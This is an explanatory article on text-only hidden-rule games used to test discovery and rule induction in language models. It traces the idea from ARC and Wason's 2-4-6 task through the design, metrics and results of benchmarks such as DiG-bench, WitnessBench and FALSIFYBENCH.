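# Text-only hidden-rule games as tests of discovery and reasoning in language models

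## Background on discovery, rule induction and confounded tests

A hidden-rule game is an interactive game whose rules, and often whose goal, the player must work out by playing. Researchers use such games to test language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The tester puts the model in a small artificial world, lists the actions it may take, explains little else, and measures how far it gets. Designers usually invent new rules, so a model should not be able to recall them from its training data, and a good score is some evidence that it worked them out. Several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) that appeared in 2026 present the games only as text, so that errors in interpreting images are not mistaken for errors in reasoning.

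### Discovery and rule induction

In this work, a player makes a discovery by finding an unexplained regularity in a system and using it to predict or control the system. In *DiG-bench*, a set of 70 text games, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) add that the regularity should help to compress past observations, so that one short rule replaces a long list of events. For example, instead of just remembering that pressing 3 opened the door on level 1, a player might learn that 3 opens any door while the player holds a key, and could then predict what will happen on level 2.

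Rule induction is the part of discovery in which a solver infers a general rule from particular cases. It cannot prove the rule, because many rules fit any finite set of cases. The result therefore depends heavily on which cases the solver sees and whether someone else chose them.

### Induction from fixed examples: the ARC puzzle

In the best-known AI test of rule induction, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the puzzle-setter picks all the cases. François Chollet published ARC in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver then receives a test input and has to construct the output. In the second version, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a puzzle typically has two to five example pairs, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours.

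The colours are only a display. In the task files, as ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2* documentation explains, a grid is a matrix of whole numbers from 0 to 9. A toy puzzle in this format might look like this:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 0 / 5 0 | 0 3 / 0 5 |
| Example 2 | 0 7 / 2 0 | 7 0 / 0 2 |
| Test | 1 0 / 0 4 | ? |

A slash separates the top row from the bottom one. The rule "mirror the grid left to right" fits both examples and gives 0 1 / 4 0 for the test. Real puzzles are much harder, and the solver must also work out the height and width of the output. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the series, describes two attempts per task and no credit for a grid that is nearly right.

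The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC-AGI series, made the format interactive with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player is given a turn-based game with no instructions or stated goal.

Puzzles with fixed examples have the advantage that every solver works from the same evidence, so no solver scores badly for having run the wrong experiments. But as Battleday and colleagues point out, this also means the puzzles cannot measure how well a solver chooses what to try next.

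### Choosing the experiments: Wason's 2-4-6 task

Psychologists were studying that choice in people well before language models existed. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the students wrote down triples of their own, with a reason for each, and after each one Wason said whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, he told them so and let them continue, for up to 45 minutes.

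The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Hardly anyone guesses this first, because 2, 4, 6 suggests something more specific, such as numbers going up in twos. Of the 29 students, six announced the correct rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one announced none. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule.

One first-year student's record shows what went wrong. She tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four fit Wason's rule, and she announced that each number is two more than the last. After Wason rejected this, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two. Her next two announcements were close variants of the same idea. She then tested 1, 4, 9 and gave the right answer in her fifth announcement.

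H is the set of triples that fit the student's guess, and R is the set that fit the true rule. Every triple that goes up in twos also goes up, so H is contained in R. A student who tests only members of H will therefore always hear "yes", and there are infinitely many of them to test. Hearing "no" doesn't refute the guess either. The triple 6, 4, 2 breaks both the guess and the true rule, so its rejection is consistent with the guess. To show that the guess is wrong, the student needs a triple outside H that fits the true rule, such as 2, 4, 7.

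Wason compared the students' triples with the reasons they had written down. Students whose first announced rule was correct had produced 8.0 triples on average before announcing it, and their mean ratio of conflicting to agreeing triples was 1.79. Students whose first announced rule was wrong had produced only 3.68 triples on average, with a mean ratio of 0.24.

Many people took the lesson to be that testing one's guess on cases that should fit it is a mistake, and called the habit confirmation bias. This is too strong. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that such positive tests can expose a wrong guess perfectly well, depending on how the guess relates to the rule. Take the guess "increasing by 2" against three possible true rules:

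| True rule | How the guess relates to it | Tests that can expose the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Only triples outside the guess: 2, 4, 7 conforms |
| Three even numbers | Overlaps it | Either: 1, 3, 5 fails, and 4, 6, 2 conforms |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Only triples inside the guess: 1, 3, 5 fails |

Wason designed his task to belong in the top row. Someone facing an unknown rule cannot tell which row applies, so they have reason to run both kinds of test.

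Klayman and Ha also describe a 1980 variant by Tweney and colleagues. The rule stayed the same, but the experimenters labelled increasing triples "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of answering yes or no. Subjects succeeded much more often, although they tested even fewer triples that didn't fit their guess than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and looked for positive cases of each. This result bears on every later test of this kind because the experimenters changed only the wording of the feedback, not the logic of the problem.

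The original 2-4-6 task would make a poor test for a language model. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) say it was very likely in models' training data, and they replace its numbers with categories of things. Newer benchmarks still use the task's format. In one DiG-bench game, which *Schema* (2026) uses as an example, the player asks whether strings it chooses satisfy a hidden rule and then has to classify new ones.

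### A hidden-rule game in formal terms

In Wason's task a triple has no effect on the triples that come after it. In most hidden-rule games an action also changes the situation in which the player takes the next one. The usual mathematical description of such a game is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the player may see less than the whole state. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Memento 3*, which presents an agent that learns the rules of games, use a version without chance. It has six parts:

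| Part | Meaning | What the player has |
|---|---|---|
| S, states | Every full situation the game can be in | Nothing directly |
| A, actions | The moves on offer | The list of moves, without their effects |
| O, observations | What the game can show after a move | One observation at a time |
| T: S × A → S, transitions | The next state, for each state and action | Nothing directly |
| ρ: S → O, observation function | What the player sees of each state | Its outputs only |
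| G ⊆ S, win condition | The states that complete the level | A signal on reaching one |

At each step t, the game is in state sₜ, the player receives the observation oₜ = ρ(sₜ) and picks an action aₜ, and the game moves to state sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). The player's evidence consists of the completion signal and the history Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The player aims to reach a state in G before running out of allowed actions.

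The classic treatment of POMDPs assumes a much better informed player. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) start from a complete and correct model of the world and look for the best way to behave in it. One of their examples is a corridor of four cells with the goal in the third. The other three cells look identical. The moves EAST and WEST work nine times in ten and otherwise take the agent the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves it in place. If the agent begins with a belief of one third in each non-goal cell, moves EAST, and does not see the goal, its beliefs should become 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. If it moves EAST again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the fourth cell rises to 0.74. The agent has narrowed down its position among identical-looking cells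 by keeping track of its moves.

Each of those numbers depends on the map and on the nine-in-ten figure. The player of a hidden-rule game has neither, and may not even know that EAST is a movement. Zhao and colleagues therefore spread the uncertainty over rules as well as states. The player's belief becomes

b(s, m) = Pr(the state is s and the true rules are m | Hₜ),

where m is a complete candidate for T, ρ and G together. No practical player can carry this calculation through for every conceivable set of rules. In its basic form their agent keeps a single written rulebook and revises it when a prediction fails.

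A rulebook that reproduces the whole history can still be wrong. In an example from the same paper, every wall so far has stood in column 7, so "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit that history equally well. The two rules predict different results only on a board with a wall somewhere else, and a player who never pushes a box there will not find out which is right. The 2-4-6 task poses the same problem, but here the player must also get the box into position before running the test. As Kaelbling and colleagues stress, every action in a POMDP both changes the state and yields information, so an experiment in a game can use up moves that the player needed for winning.

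### Several abilities behind one score

Four technical terms recur in reports of these tests. Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its history and carries out its actions. An agentic harness also gives the model tools such as code execution, files and managed memory.

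Each of these details can act as a confound, something other than the ability under test that also affects the score. In 1960, Wason tried to prevent one by having the students keep a written record of every triple and its outcome, because he thought that relying on memory would distort their reasoning. A language model's record is the history in its context window, which can grow too long to fit. In 6.1% of runs, Battleday and colleagues had to cut the oldest steps from the history.

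In a game, the player must also do more than state the rule correctly. In the Game of Hidden Rules, a research environment from the University of Wisconsin, the player sorts coloured shapes into four buckets under an unstated rule. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) treats identifying the rule and learning to act on it as two coupled challenges. A player can manage one without the other. In *Witness*, a benchmark of path-drawing puzzles, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that one cannot tell from a low success rate whether the model misread the state, missed the rule or planned badly.

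Add memory to their list and the problem takes a simple form. Suppose that a player wins only if it reads the state correctly, finds the rule, plans a route to the goal and remembers what it needs. Then

P(win) = p(read) × p(rule) × p(plan) × p(remember),

where each factor is the chance of getting that part right given success on the parts before it. A win rate of 0.4 could come from a model that reads every board perfectly and finds the rule in 40% of games. It could equally come from a model that misreads 60% of boards and is otherwise faultless. Four factors of 0.8 give 0.41, which nobody could tell apart from either in a benchmark of ordinary size.

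A product of four factors simplifies real play. A player who misreads a wall may see a counterexample to a correct rule and discard the rule. A player who forgets an observation may return to a rule that the observation had refuted. Players can also succeed by luck, and the ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges in *ARC-AGI-3* that an agent pressing buttons at random will sometimes complete an easy opening level. Writing the game as text is meant to bring the first factor close to one. It does not directly change the other three, and the model still has to read the text correctly.

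## How a hidden-rule text game is built and played

### A toy game, move by move

A hidden-rule game can be small enough to write out in full. Suppose the state is a string of three letters, each A or B, and the game starts at AAB. The player has two keys, 1 and 2. The designer has settled on these rules and tells the player none of them:

- Key 1 rotates the string one place to the left, so the first letter moves to the end.
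- Key 2 flips the first letter (A becomes B, B becomes A), but only if the last letter is B. Otherwise nothing happens.
- The player wins the level at BBB.

A careful player might get through it like this:

| Move | Key | Before | After | What the player can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | AAB | ABA | Key 1 rotates the string, or swaps its last two letters |
| 2 | 2 | ABA | ABA | Key 2 does nothing here |
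| 3 | 1 | ABA | BAA | It rotates: a swap would have given AAB |
| 4 | 2 | BAA | BAA | Key 2 does nothing here either |
| 5 | 1 | BAA | AAB | Rotation again, back to the start |
| 6 | 2 | AAB | BAB | Key 2 changes the first letter here |
| 7 | 2 | BAB | AAB | Key 2 works without AA at the start, and works in both directions |
| 8 | 2 | AAB | BAB | As predicted |
| 9 | 1 | BAB | ABB | As predicted |
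| 10 | 2 | ABB | BBB | Level won |

After move 4, the player could reasonably conclude that key 2 does nothing. Move 6 shows that it can change the string, and the player now has to explain why 2 works at AAB but not at ABA or BAA. Two guesses fit all three cases. Key 2 might work when the last letter is B, or when the string starts with AA. Pressing 2 again at ABA or BAA wouldn't help the player choose between them, because 2 would do nothing there under either guess. BAB is a better test because it ends in B but doesn't start with AA, so 2 should change the string there only if the last-letter guess is right. The string changes, which rules out the AA guess.

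The player can now plan. From AAB, pressing 2, 1, 2 gives BAB, ABB and then BBB, and no shorter sequence wins. Someone who knew the rules would have pressed those three keys at the start, so the player used seven of the ten moves to learn how the keys work.

Move 7 also undid move 6. A player who had pressed 1 and then 2 at that point would have won in eight moves, but without ever seeing key 2 turn a B into an A. That player would be less prepared for a later level that depended on this effect.

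Even after winning, the player can't be sure what the goal was. The player has already seen that ABA and BAB don't win, so the goal can't be "any string that reads the same backwards", but it could be "every letter is B" or "all the letters match". Reaching AAA would show which is right, but no sequence of keys leads there from AAB, so the player could only find out on another level.

The game would be much harder if the display showed only the first two letters. ABA and ABB would both appear as AB, and pressing 2 would do nothing in one case and win the level in the other. The player would then have to work out the missing letter from the moves so far, much as the agent in Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor works out its position.

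### DiG-bench: short strings and a sandbox

The 70 games of DiG-bench, which Battleday and colleagues released in August 2026, follow the same plan. The player sees a short string, often a single line, made up mostly of letters, digits and ordinary punctuation. Some games add a line or two, for example to show an inventory or to place a cursor under a character, but they never build a large grid. In some games several states produce the same string, as in the two-letter version of the toy game.

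Every action is a single character. Most games have fewer than ten actions, and Clark (2026) gives the full range as 2 to 34 in *Import AI 469*, an issue of an AI research newsletter. The available keys and their effects can change during play, so a player may have to work out what a key does more than once.

A game has between 1 and 16 levels, each with a limit on steps. A player who runs out of steps loses a life and tries the level again. Players also lose a life when they reach certain states, and the game ends when no lives remain. The model knows this much from its instructions. On each turn it receives the current string, the level number, its remaining lives and steps, and the list of legal keys. It answers with exactly one key. Human players got nearly the same instructions, plus advice to take their time and make notes on paper.

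Step limits discourage experiments. With a limit of eight steps, the careful player of the toy game would have lost a life two moves short of winning. Many DiG-bench games therefore include a creative mode, a sandbox that the player enters and leaves with the slash key. Its rules are the same as the main game's or close to them. Steps taken there don't count towards the level's limit, although a large separate cap applies. The sandbox usually starts from a different state, so players can't copy a solution from it and have to learn a rule they can use in the main game.

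Battleday and colleagues illustrate this with game P-21. On the second level, the player learns that pressing the full stop while holding an "n" builds a bridge. The third level has a triple barrier, written "vvv", and the bridge is too short to cross it. The player switches to creative mode, experiments, and finds that standing on a "~" triples the effect. Back in the main game, the player can no longer win the current attempt, so they let the remaining steps run out and restart the level. This time the player carries the "~" to the barrier, stands on it, activates the "n" to build a bridge three times as long, and crosses it to reach the goal, "g".

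This sequence is fairly demanding. The player has to know what the "n" does before the experiment makes sense, recognise a lost position, and give up an attempt on purpose. Pressing keys until something works would be unlikely to produce this sequence.

The other discoveries that Battleday and colleagues list for the public games are quite varied:

- In P-8, lilies grow only on the graves of roses.
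- In P-9, stepping over an underscore reverses the order of a sequence of goals.
- In P-13, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them.
- In P-20, a word's meaning gives a clue to how the brackets act on it.

Some of these draw on material in a language model's training data. In the classic logic puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, so a model trained on the puzzle starts P-13 with a good guess that fails under one condition. *ARC-AGI-3* avoids this kind of help by banning letters, numbers and cultural symbols from its games. A text game can hardly do the same, so taking away the images removes one confound but allows another, verbal knowledge. Battleday and colleagues criticise DiscoveryWorld, an earlier benchmark of simulated science, for entangling discovery with scientific knowledge. Yet knowing some chemistry also gives a player a head start in their own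 P-18, where the player has to find out that some sliders control rate constants, the numbers that set how fast a reaction runs.

Battleday and colleagues name six design choices intended to measure discovery by itself. The games use short strings because text is the natural domain of language models and leaves no picture or layout to misread. The games are also short enough that most records of play fit in the context window, so a model can learn within one conversation without retraining or elaborate memory management. Human experts invented all the games, and the team keeps 49 of the 70 private so that models can't learn them in training. The mechanisms differ from game to game so that a model can't master the whole benchmark by overcoming one obstacle.

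The designers regard experiments as central to discovery, so they included a creative mode and don't penalise a player for using many steps within the limit. They also accept that discovery takes effort. People found many of the games hard, but at least one person beat each game on the first attempt, which suggests that none depends on information a player couldn't get.

The sixth choice was to set the difficulty close to what current models can manage. Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into seven tiers by how hard models found them and published three from each tier, for a total of 21 public games. Because the models' own results define the tiers, scores fall from tier 1 to tier 7 by construction. The fall does not show that some separately measured property of the games makes them harder.

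### WitnessBench: path puzzles from a pipeline

Ning and colleagues object that a single line of text has no spatial structure. Their benchmark, WitnessBench, followed in September 2026. It also uses text, but arranges the characters on a two-dimensional board, with a legend that explains the symbols. The games imitate *The Witness*, a 2016 video game in which the player draws a path from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid.

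The player has four movement keys, one key to submit the path and one to reset the level. The instructions explain the submit and reset keys, but the player has to find out which direction each movement key stands for. The instructions also reveal more of the goal than DiG-bench does, where a player may not know what kind of result counts as success. Here the player is told to draw a path and that some paths will fail, and has to discover a constraint.

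Players can also learn from failed attempts. If a player tries to walk through a wall, the board doesn't change. If a player submits a path that breaks a rule, the game highlights the path and the offending cells. This feedback shows where the attempt went wrong, whereas Wason's students heard only "yes" or "no" about a whole triple, and a different bad path may show something else. In a few games, the player must first discover how to get hints from the board.

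There are 8 public games for validation and 17 private ones for testing. Another 22 public games, called WitnessGym, are for training models. Each private game has 20 levels. The first five introduce the rules on small boards, so of the four factors from the previous section, they depend mostly on finding the rule. The later levels use larger boards and depend increasingly on planning and drawing a valid path under rules the player should know by then. The model gets 300 actions per level, including failed attempts, and has no sandbox. An unsolved level ends the run.

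A pipeline called WitnessForge generates most of the games, including all 17 private ones. It turns an idea for a rule, stated in ordinary language, into a working game with levels. Its most important component is a program that lists every path from start to goal that never visits the same point twice. A board of three by three dots has 12 such paths between opposite corners, and a board of five by five has 8,512. The pipeline applies the hidden rule to the whole list to get the exact set of solutions, so it can check a rule by comparing sets.

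For example, an invented rule might require the path on the three-by-three board to pass through the centre dot. Ten of the 12 paths satisfy this rule, and the other two run around the edge.

The pipeline first tests whether a rule's description is clear. It generates two programs independently from the same description and compares their results on every path. For "passes through the centre", the programs should agree. For "goes around the centre", one program might accept a path that touches the centre dot while the other rejects it. The pipeline uses such disagreements to revise the programs, for up to four rounds, and drops the rule if they still disagree.

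Next the pipeline removes the rule and counts the valid paths again. The number must rise, as it does here from 10 to 12. A rule such as "the path must not cross itself" would fail because none of the listed paths crosses itself, so the player could never notice the rule. The pipeline also compares each new rule with those already in its archive, and it discards rules that amount to a condition on the path's length, such as "visit every dot", which on this board means the same as "take eight steps".

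A sound rule can still produce useless levels. Someone who had never noticed the centre rule and picked one of the 12 paths at random would be right five times out of six. The pipeline therefore tests every candidate level in several ways:

- The shortest solution must take at least five actions.
- Removing the rule must add solutions on that particular board.
- Simple strategies that ignore the rule must fail.
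- Random play must succeed with a probability of at most 0.004, or once in 250 attempts.

The toy game would fail both because its shortest solution takes only three presses and because a player who presses three keys at random wins one time in eight. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* sets a limit of one in 10,000, which looks stricter, but it makes allowances for opening levels. On the first level of one of its public games, random play wins exactly one time in 355. How strict such a limit is depends on how long the random player may keep playing, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

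The WitnessBench pipeline then chooses and orders the levels so that together they rule out a prepared list of wrong theories. For each theory on the list, at least one level has a stored solution that the theory would forbid, which serves as a counterexample. This addresses a problem with the 2-4-6 task, where a student could test triples forever without meeting a counterexample. The designers still can't guarantee that the player will draw a path that reveals one, or that the player's mistake is on the list.

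Finally, a language model that did not help build the game plays it without knowing the rules, to test whether a player can work them out from interaction alone. (This follows the main text of Ning and colleagues; in their pseudocode, humans do the blind judging at this stage.) A separate audit rebuilds all the filters from scratch and attacks the levels with new strategies, and the pipeline replays each stored solution in the finished game.

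The pipeline rejected only 5 of 42 candidate rules, most often because models could not learn them. It rejected 97% of candidate levels, because random play could solve them or they had too many solutions. The 760 levels that remained imply a pool of around 25,000 candidate levels. Thinking of a rule was evidently much easier than finding boards on which a player who hasn't understood it will reliably fail.

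A rejected rule that no tested model can learn may be a bad rule, with too little evidence on the board, or a good rule that is beyond current models, which a test of discovery should include. Blind play by a model cannot distinguish between these cases, but a human solution could. Battleday and colleagues use human solutions to justify keeping games that most models lose.

### Handcrafted and generated games compared

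*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. It has 20 hand-designed game templates, each of which generates many versions from a seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. The versions differ in layout, characters or the details of the hidden rule. The games are set in short stories with deliberately odd rules. In one, working hard does nothing for the player's career, but stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. In half of the games, the visible situation changes from one attempt to the next while the core rule stays the same, so the player has to carry over the rule rather than a list of moves.

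| | DiG-bench | WitnessBench | Learn2Play Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 70 games | 25 games | 20 templates |
| Origin of the rules | Human experts | Mostly a pipeline | The researchers, by hand |
| Display | A short string | A board of characters with a legend | A description and a list of valid actions |
| Goal | Hidden | A valid path, with "valid" unexplained | Stated |
| Room for experiments | Creative mode in many games | Attempts within the action limit | Five or ten attempts per game |
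| Source of new material | More work by hand | New rules and boards from the pipeline | New seeds under the same core rule |

Handcrafted games are clearly more varied. All WitnessBench games use the same type of board, the same six keys and the same task of drawing a path. Only the constraint changes, so a model that has understood one game already knows a good deal about the next. In DiG-bench, by contrast, knowing how lilies grow in one game doesn't help with another game about knaves. Generated rules can also repeat familiar ideas without anyone noticing. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their novelty check covers the tested boards and the archive of earlier rules, and cannot guarantee that a rule is absent from a model's training data.

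Games written by hand also need a check for repetition. *ARC-AGI-3* checked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs a 100-line program, and one program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar.

That project also gives an idea of how much work and money handcrafting takes. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a game studio with a purpose-built engine, and each developer worked best with three or four games in progress at once. Coming up with ideas was often harder than programming them. The studio tested 414 candidates, and the final sets contain 135 games. It paid its 486 testers at least $115 per session, or more than $55,000 in total before bonuses and salaries.

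Having a language model create the games without constraints takes less work but doesn't work very well. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that this often produces repetitive, inconsistent or poorly specified games. In their benchmark, unlike in DiG-bench, the model being tested knows the rules and has to find a hidden state by asking questions, but building the games posed a similar problem. They specified which kinds of hidden structure and reasoning each game should involve, and three language models then proposed more than 2,000 games within those limits. Having a model program each game from scratch led to errors, so Fan and colleagues wrote the code for shared tasks once, such as reading the player's actions and checking answers, and let the models fill in only the logic of each game. About 550 games remained after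 a difficulty test, and a final review that included manual inspection reduced them to 474.

The difficulty test removed games that the models solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to separate the models of its day, but it also excludes the hardest games, some of which a better model or a person might have solved. Claude 4.5 helped generate and filter the games and was later one of the seven models tested, so the selection may favor it in ways that are hard to detect.

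Generated games also require human work. Generation reduces the work of inventing and programming games more than the work of checking their quality. People still inspected Fan and colleagues' games, and members of Ning and colleagues' team played the validation and test levels without knowing the rules, to provide a standard for comparison.

The best argument for generating games is that it can keep supplying new tests. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark as a process for producing tests, in which a language model invents games and then programs them, although players are given the rules. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of stories in which the solver must discover what the question is, takes the idea furthest. It argues that because seeds generate every puzzle, nothing in the benchmark is fixed and so nothing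 has to stay secret.

This argument doesn't carry over easily to hidden-rule games, where the rule is the secret. A new seed for the office game may bring new colleagues, but someone who knows about the lunches still knows how to get promoted. Ning and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on one set of boards and then tested it on other boards with the same rules. In one game, the number of levels it completed on the new boards rose from 0.75 to 5.94, close to its 6.44 on the training boards. Results changed much less in the other three games they compared, but the first case shows that new boards may offer little protection once a model has learned the rule.

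Designers therefore need new rules to renew a hidden-rule game properly. WitnessForge can supply them, but only in more path puzzles. Ning and colleagues intend to use it to refresh their private set from time to time. The DiG-bench team would have to invent new games by hand. A new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so old and new scores can be compared only if some of the same models play both sets.

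## Query games, text worlds and simulated experiments

In DiG-bench and WitnessBench, a player has to find a rule and use it to win. In a query game, the player only has to find the rule. As in Wason's task, the player proposes cases, is told whether they fit the rule, and finally names it. Every action before that is an experiment, so researchers can judge each one as well as the final answer. Other text benchmarks replace the experiments with fixed demonstrations, or place them in a story or a simulated laboratory where prior knowledge helps.

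### How a query eliminates hypotheses

Suppose that a player of Wason's task knows that 2, 4, 6 fits and is considering eight rules. All eight allow 2, 4, 6, but they disagree about other triples:

| Candidate rule | 8, 10, 12 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 6, 10 | 2, 4, 7 | 7, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes up in twos | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Three even numbers | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Increasing even numbers | yes | no | yes | no | no |
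| Middle number is the mean of the others | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Third number is the sum of the others | no | no | no | no | no |
| Increasing numbers (the true rule) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Three positive numbers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No number repeats | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A player with eight candidate rules tries 2, 4, 7 and gets a "yes", which eliminates the five rules that predicted "no". The player then tries 7, 4, 2 and gets a "no", which eliminates two more and leaves one.

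Wason's first-year student did less well against this list. Her first triple (8, 10, 12) eliminated only the sum rule, and her next two (14, 16, 18) and (20, 22, 24) eliminated nothing. Her fourth (1, 3, 5) eliminated the two rules about even numbers. Her fifth (2, 6, 10) left four rules by eliminating "goes up in twos", which Wason had already rejected when she announced it.

If V₀ is the set of candidates at the start and Vₖ the set that still fits after k answers, the share eliminated is

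Eₖ = 1 − |Vₖ| / |V₀|.

The student's share after five queries, E₅, is 1 − 4/8, or 50%. The other player reached 87.5% after two queries, which is the highest possible value when the true rule is one of the eight.

The best query is usually one that splits the remaining candidates evenly. In a game from the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, the player must find a hidden number from 1 to 4. "Is it odd?" leaves two numbers whatever the answer. "Is it 3?" leaves one number a quarter of the time and three otherwise, or 2.5 on average. Splitting the candidates evenly always finds the number in two questions, while guessing one number at a time can take three.

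In *WILT*, Banatt, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models' tests eliminated possible rules. A model could test up to 30 triples against a hidden rule and then had one guess, written as a short Python function. The researchers generated 2,000 random functions as candidate rules and crossed off those that disagreed with the answers the model had received. They accepted a final guess only if it matched the true rule on more than 74,000 triples.

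The best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of 50 rules. Some models wasted many queries. DeepSeek-v2.5-chat used about 27 per rule, and almost ten of those repeated earlier ones. DeepSeek-v2-chat narrowed the list of candidates quickly in its first few turns but still found only three rules.

In another experiment, Banatt and colleagues gave models the queries and answers that a different model had collected. OpenAI's o1-mini found 13 rules with its own queries and 19 with those of chatgpt-4o-latest, which was more than any model had found alone. It was apparently worse at choosing queries than at drawing conclusions from the answers. These scores are a poor guide to current models, but the experiment is a good way to measure the two skills separately.

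Eₖ depends on the candidate list. Adding a hundred variants of "three positive numbers" to the table would make 7, 4, 2 look like an excellent query. No list can include every rule a player might think of. The rule "increasing, unless the first number is 12", for example, would be consistent with the answers to all five triples.

### Measuring attempts to refute a guess

Researchers can avoid the candidate list by comparing each query with the player's current guess. The measures below give quite different pictures of the student's first four triples, if her guess was "goes up in twos" throughout:

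| Measure | Definition | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-test share | Tests expected to fit the guess, out of all tests | 100% |
| I:C ratio | Tests incompatible with the guess, divided by compatible ones | 0 |
| Conclusive falsification rate | Share of tests whose answer refutes the guess | 0% |
| Share eliminated, E₄ | Candidates ruled out, out of the eight above | 37.5% |

None of the student's tests could have refuted her own guess, but they ruled out three rival guesses. A positive test can therefore be informative even when it cannot refute the guess. The first three measures do not capture this.

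*Failing to Falsify* (by Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues) used Wason's I:C ratio. Each game began with a triple that fit four prepared rules, one of them the hidden rule, and the model then alternated between stating a guess and testing a triple for up to 45 rounds. With ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode (written reasoning before the answer) turned off to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tested triples that didn't fit their guesses tended to do better.

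The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to reverse a property of its last triple. "Dual goal" is the DAX and MED version of the task, in which the model looks for two complementary rules. The reported average success rate rose from 42% to 56%, figures that match the average for the six models in thinking mode. For the five models not in thinking mode, the paper's results average 19% with ordinary instructions, 25% with "think in opposites" and only 13% with "dual goal".

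The instructions are better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the testing habit and success changed with it. But the habit can't explain every gain. Switching on thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% even though its I:C ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, meaning that about seven in eight tests fitted its guess. Adding "think in opposites" raised the ratio to 0.54 and success to 61%, so better reasoning and better tests both seem to help.

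FALSIFYBENCH, released by Bertolazzi and colleagues in June 2026, replaces the numbers in Wason's task with words. If the hidden rule is "animals", the player might first see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates. It states a hypothesis, proposes three more items, and learns whether they fit the rule. It has 20 turns and may continue after a wrong guess. Because the opening items come from a narrower category than the rule, the first guess tends to be too narrow, as in Wason's task.

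Across 12 models and 100 games, GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest success rate, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 41%. Of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, 27% were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. A higher share of positive tests was associated with less success (rank correlation −0.78) and fewer conclusive falsifications (−0.94).

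Each model also played the tester in its own games, so a model might have played poorly because it received wrong answers. Human annotators checked a sample, and in a statistical model of all 1,200 games, the tester's errors had no clear effect on success. The game design limits general conclusions more, because the researchers built the games to reward negative tests, which cannot expose a guess that is too broad.

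Another difficulty with words is that their spelling can distract the model, even with pictures removed. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed a rule about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a", at some point in 92% of its failed games. This figure probably overstates how much spelling contributed to failure, because failed games run to the turn limit, which gives the model more time to propose odd rules.

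### What the player does with the answers

A good query is useful only if the player handles the answer properly. Fan and colleagues tested this separately by having the game give a false answer to the second query and correct it on the next turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 74.2% to 57.6%, and GPT-5.4's from 49.2% to 36.7%. Irrelevant text in the rules and answers lowered success rates less, by about four and six points respectively.

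They also gave models the answers to every possible query and asked which ones were unnecessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro discarded 83% of the answers, and its success rate fell from 70.8% with the full set to 48.9% with what remained. It could often use evidence without being able to tell which parts mattered.

Fan and colleagues also calculate an efficiency score by dividing the success rate by the average number of turns in successful games. Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same success rate, but Claude needed 12.9 turns on average and Gemini 6.8. Formatting errors may partly explain low success rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 316 games because it formatted a query or answer incorrectly. If that count covers all 2,370 game instances, these errors account for about half of its failures.

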